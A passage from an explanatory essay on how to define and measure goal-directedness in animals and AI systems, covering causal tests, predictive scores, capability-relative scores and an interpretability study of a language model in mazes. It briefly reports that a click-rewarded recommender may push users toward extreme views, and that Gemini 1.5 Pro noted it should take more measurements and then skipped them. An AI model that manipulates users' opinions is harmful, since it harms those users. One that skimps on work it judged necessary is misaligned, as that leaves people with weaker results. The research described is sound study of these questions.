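An experimenter can then change the ice or the usual place of the cheese and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

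| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

A mouse seeking the cheese will go right under the first set of conditions and left under the other two. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do equally well under the first set but would still go right under the others. The test is close to Bennett's version of Charles Taylor's law, in which an animal does something if it has registered that doing so will bring about its goal.

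Another experiment can distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. A similar test can show that the builders are aiming for the house and not the sawdust. They would presumably build the same house if sawing left no dust, but they would act differently if their usual methods no longer produced a house. The test cannot distinguish between the two machines that keep three pegs in a regular triangle, because no experiment can make the sides equal without making the angles equal.

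The test also handles the alchemists better than Flint's definition does. If heating mercury for a month produced the philosopher's stone, an alchemist who learned of this would heat mercury. But the test does not cover people who tried to square the circle, because no change in the world would make the construction possible.

The marble correctly fails the test, but so does the thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning the cooler on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues answer that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen successful behavior. After training, the system no longer adapts when the effects of its actions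 change, but the training process would have produced a different system if the actions had had those effects during training.

They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which brings history back into a theory of goals. The torpedo that came together by chance in a scrapyard would not be an agent even in their extended sense. But Ashby's homeostat seems to pass the test without help from its maker, since it would reset its own connections if someone reversed one of them.

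Kenton and colleagues also applied their method to a proposal for recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. A system rewarded for clicks might push people toward extreme views, because their clicks then become easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier suggested, with other colleagues, rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real ones. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers usually build such models from data about past users. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the data would change, then the model, and then what the system recommended. By their test, such a system could be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, not just as a by-product.

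Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best action open to them. Real animals and machines don't, so one that fails to adapt may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

### Measuring goal-directedness in AI models

Two teams have developed ways to measure such ideas numerically. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is reasonable if it helps predict the system's behavior. They compare the best prediction based on a goal with a random guess.

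Suppose that cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that a mouse that can see it goes toward it with probability *q*. The best prediction based on wanting or avoiding cheese assigns the same probability, *q*, to that choice. The score is then

*q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) + ln 2.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behavior is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give avoidance a negative sign.

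The equilibrium problem applies in full. If we replace the cheese with the bottom of a bowl and treat the direction a marble rolls as its choice, the marble scores 0.69. The problem of impossible goals also applies. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so an alchemist would score zero for pursuing the philosopher's stone.

One experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the multiple-goal problem. A simulated agent crossed a 4-by-10 grid toward a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it off course. As they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the agent's score for reaching the region fell, because success became easier and so gave less evidence of a goal. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares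 of the region, so it seemed to be aiming at those squares in particular.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, if a rat can get food only by reaching the center of a maze, its score for reaching the center cannot be lower than its score for getting food. The measure therefore cannot show that the food is the rat's real goal, whereas the experiments Kenton and colleagues propose could. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their results depend heavily on which variables someone chooses to measure. At the extreme, any system whose behavior is not random gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

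Failure is easier to handle if one allows for ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its capabilities for the goal it has been given:

(actual result − random result) / (best result within its capabilities − random result).

For example, suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random choices give an average height of 15 centimeters. A model that could average 17 but averages 16 scores 0.5. A second model measures blocks less accurately and could average only 16. If it does average 16, it scores 1 because it has done as well as it could, even though its towers are no taller than the first model's.

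Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately to estimate the models' capabilities. In March and April 2025, they gave eight models three to five simulated blocks each. The models could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once measured each block a single time, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models are now old, so the method is more interesting than their scores.

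In another test, the tower fell partway through, and the experimenters recorded whether the model rebuilt it. This directly tests persistence in Nagel's sense. The models ranked much as they did on the main scores, except for the Gemini models.

The formula does not identify a model's goal, because the experimenters supply the goal in their instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing a mixture of goals quite efficiently.

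In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked directly for competing goals. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes toward a goal square. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. In others there was a key but no door, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In those mazes, 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the mazes with doors could not have told whether the model was attracted to keys or planned to open the door.

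They also tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the maze. They trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model represented the walls, the goal and itself. They called the result a "cognitive map", a term from Tolman's later work on rats. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map. Scheffler's critics of behavioral theories wanted this kind of evidence, because it could show that a system is pursuing a goal even when it moves away from that goal.

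The figure needs some caution because there were only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would have fitted an inaccurate map by chance. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the network found. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity where they had read the map, one layer at a time, the model's choice of moves did not change. It changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the words describing the maze or just before the model answered.
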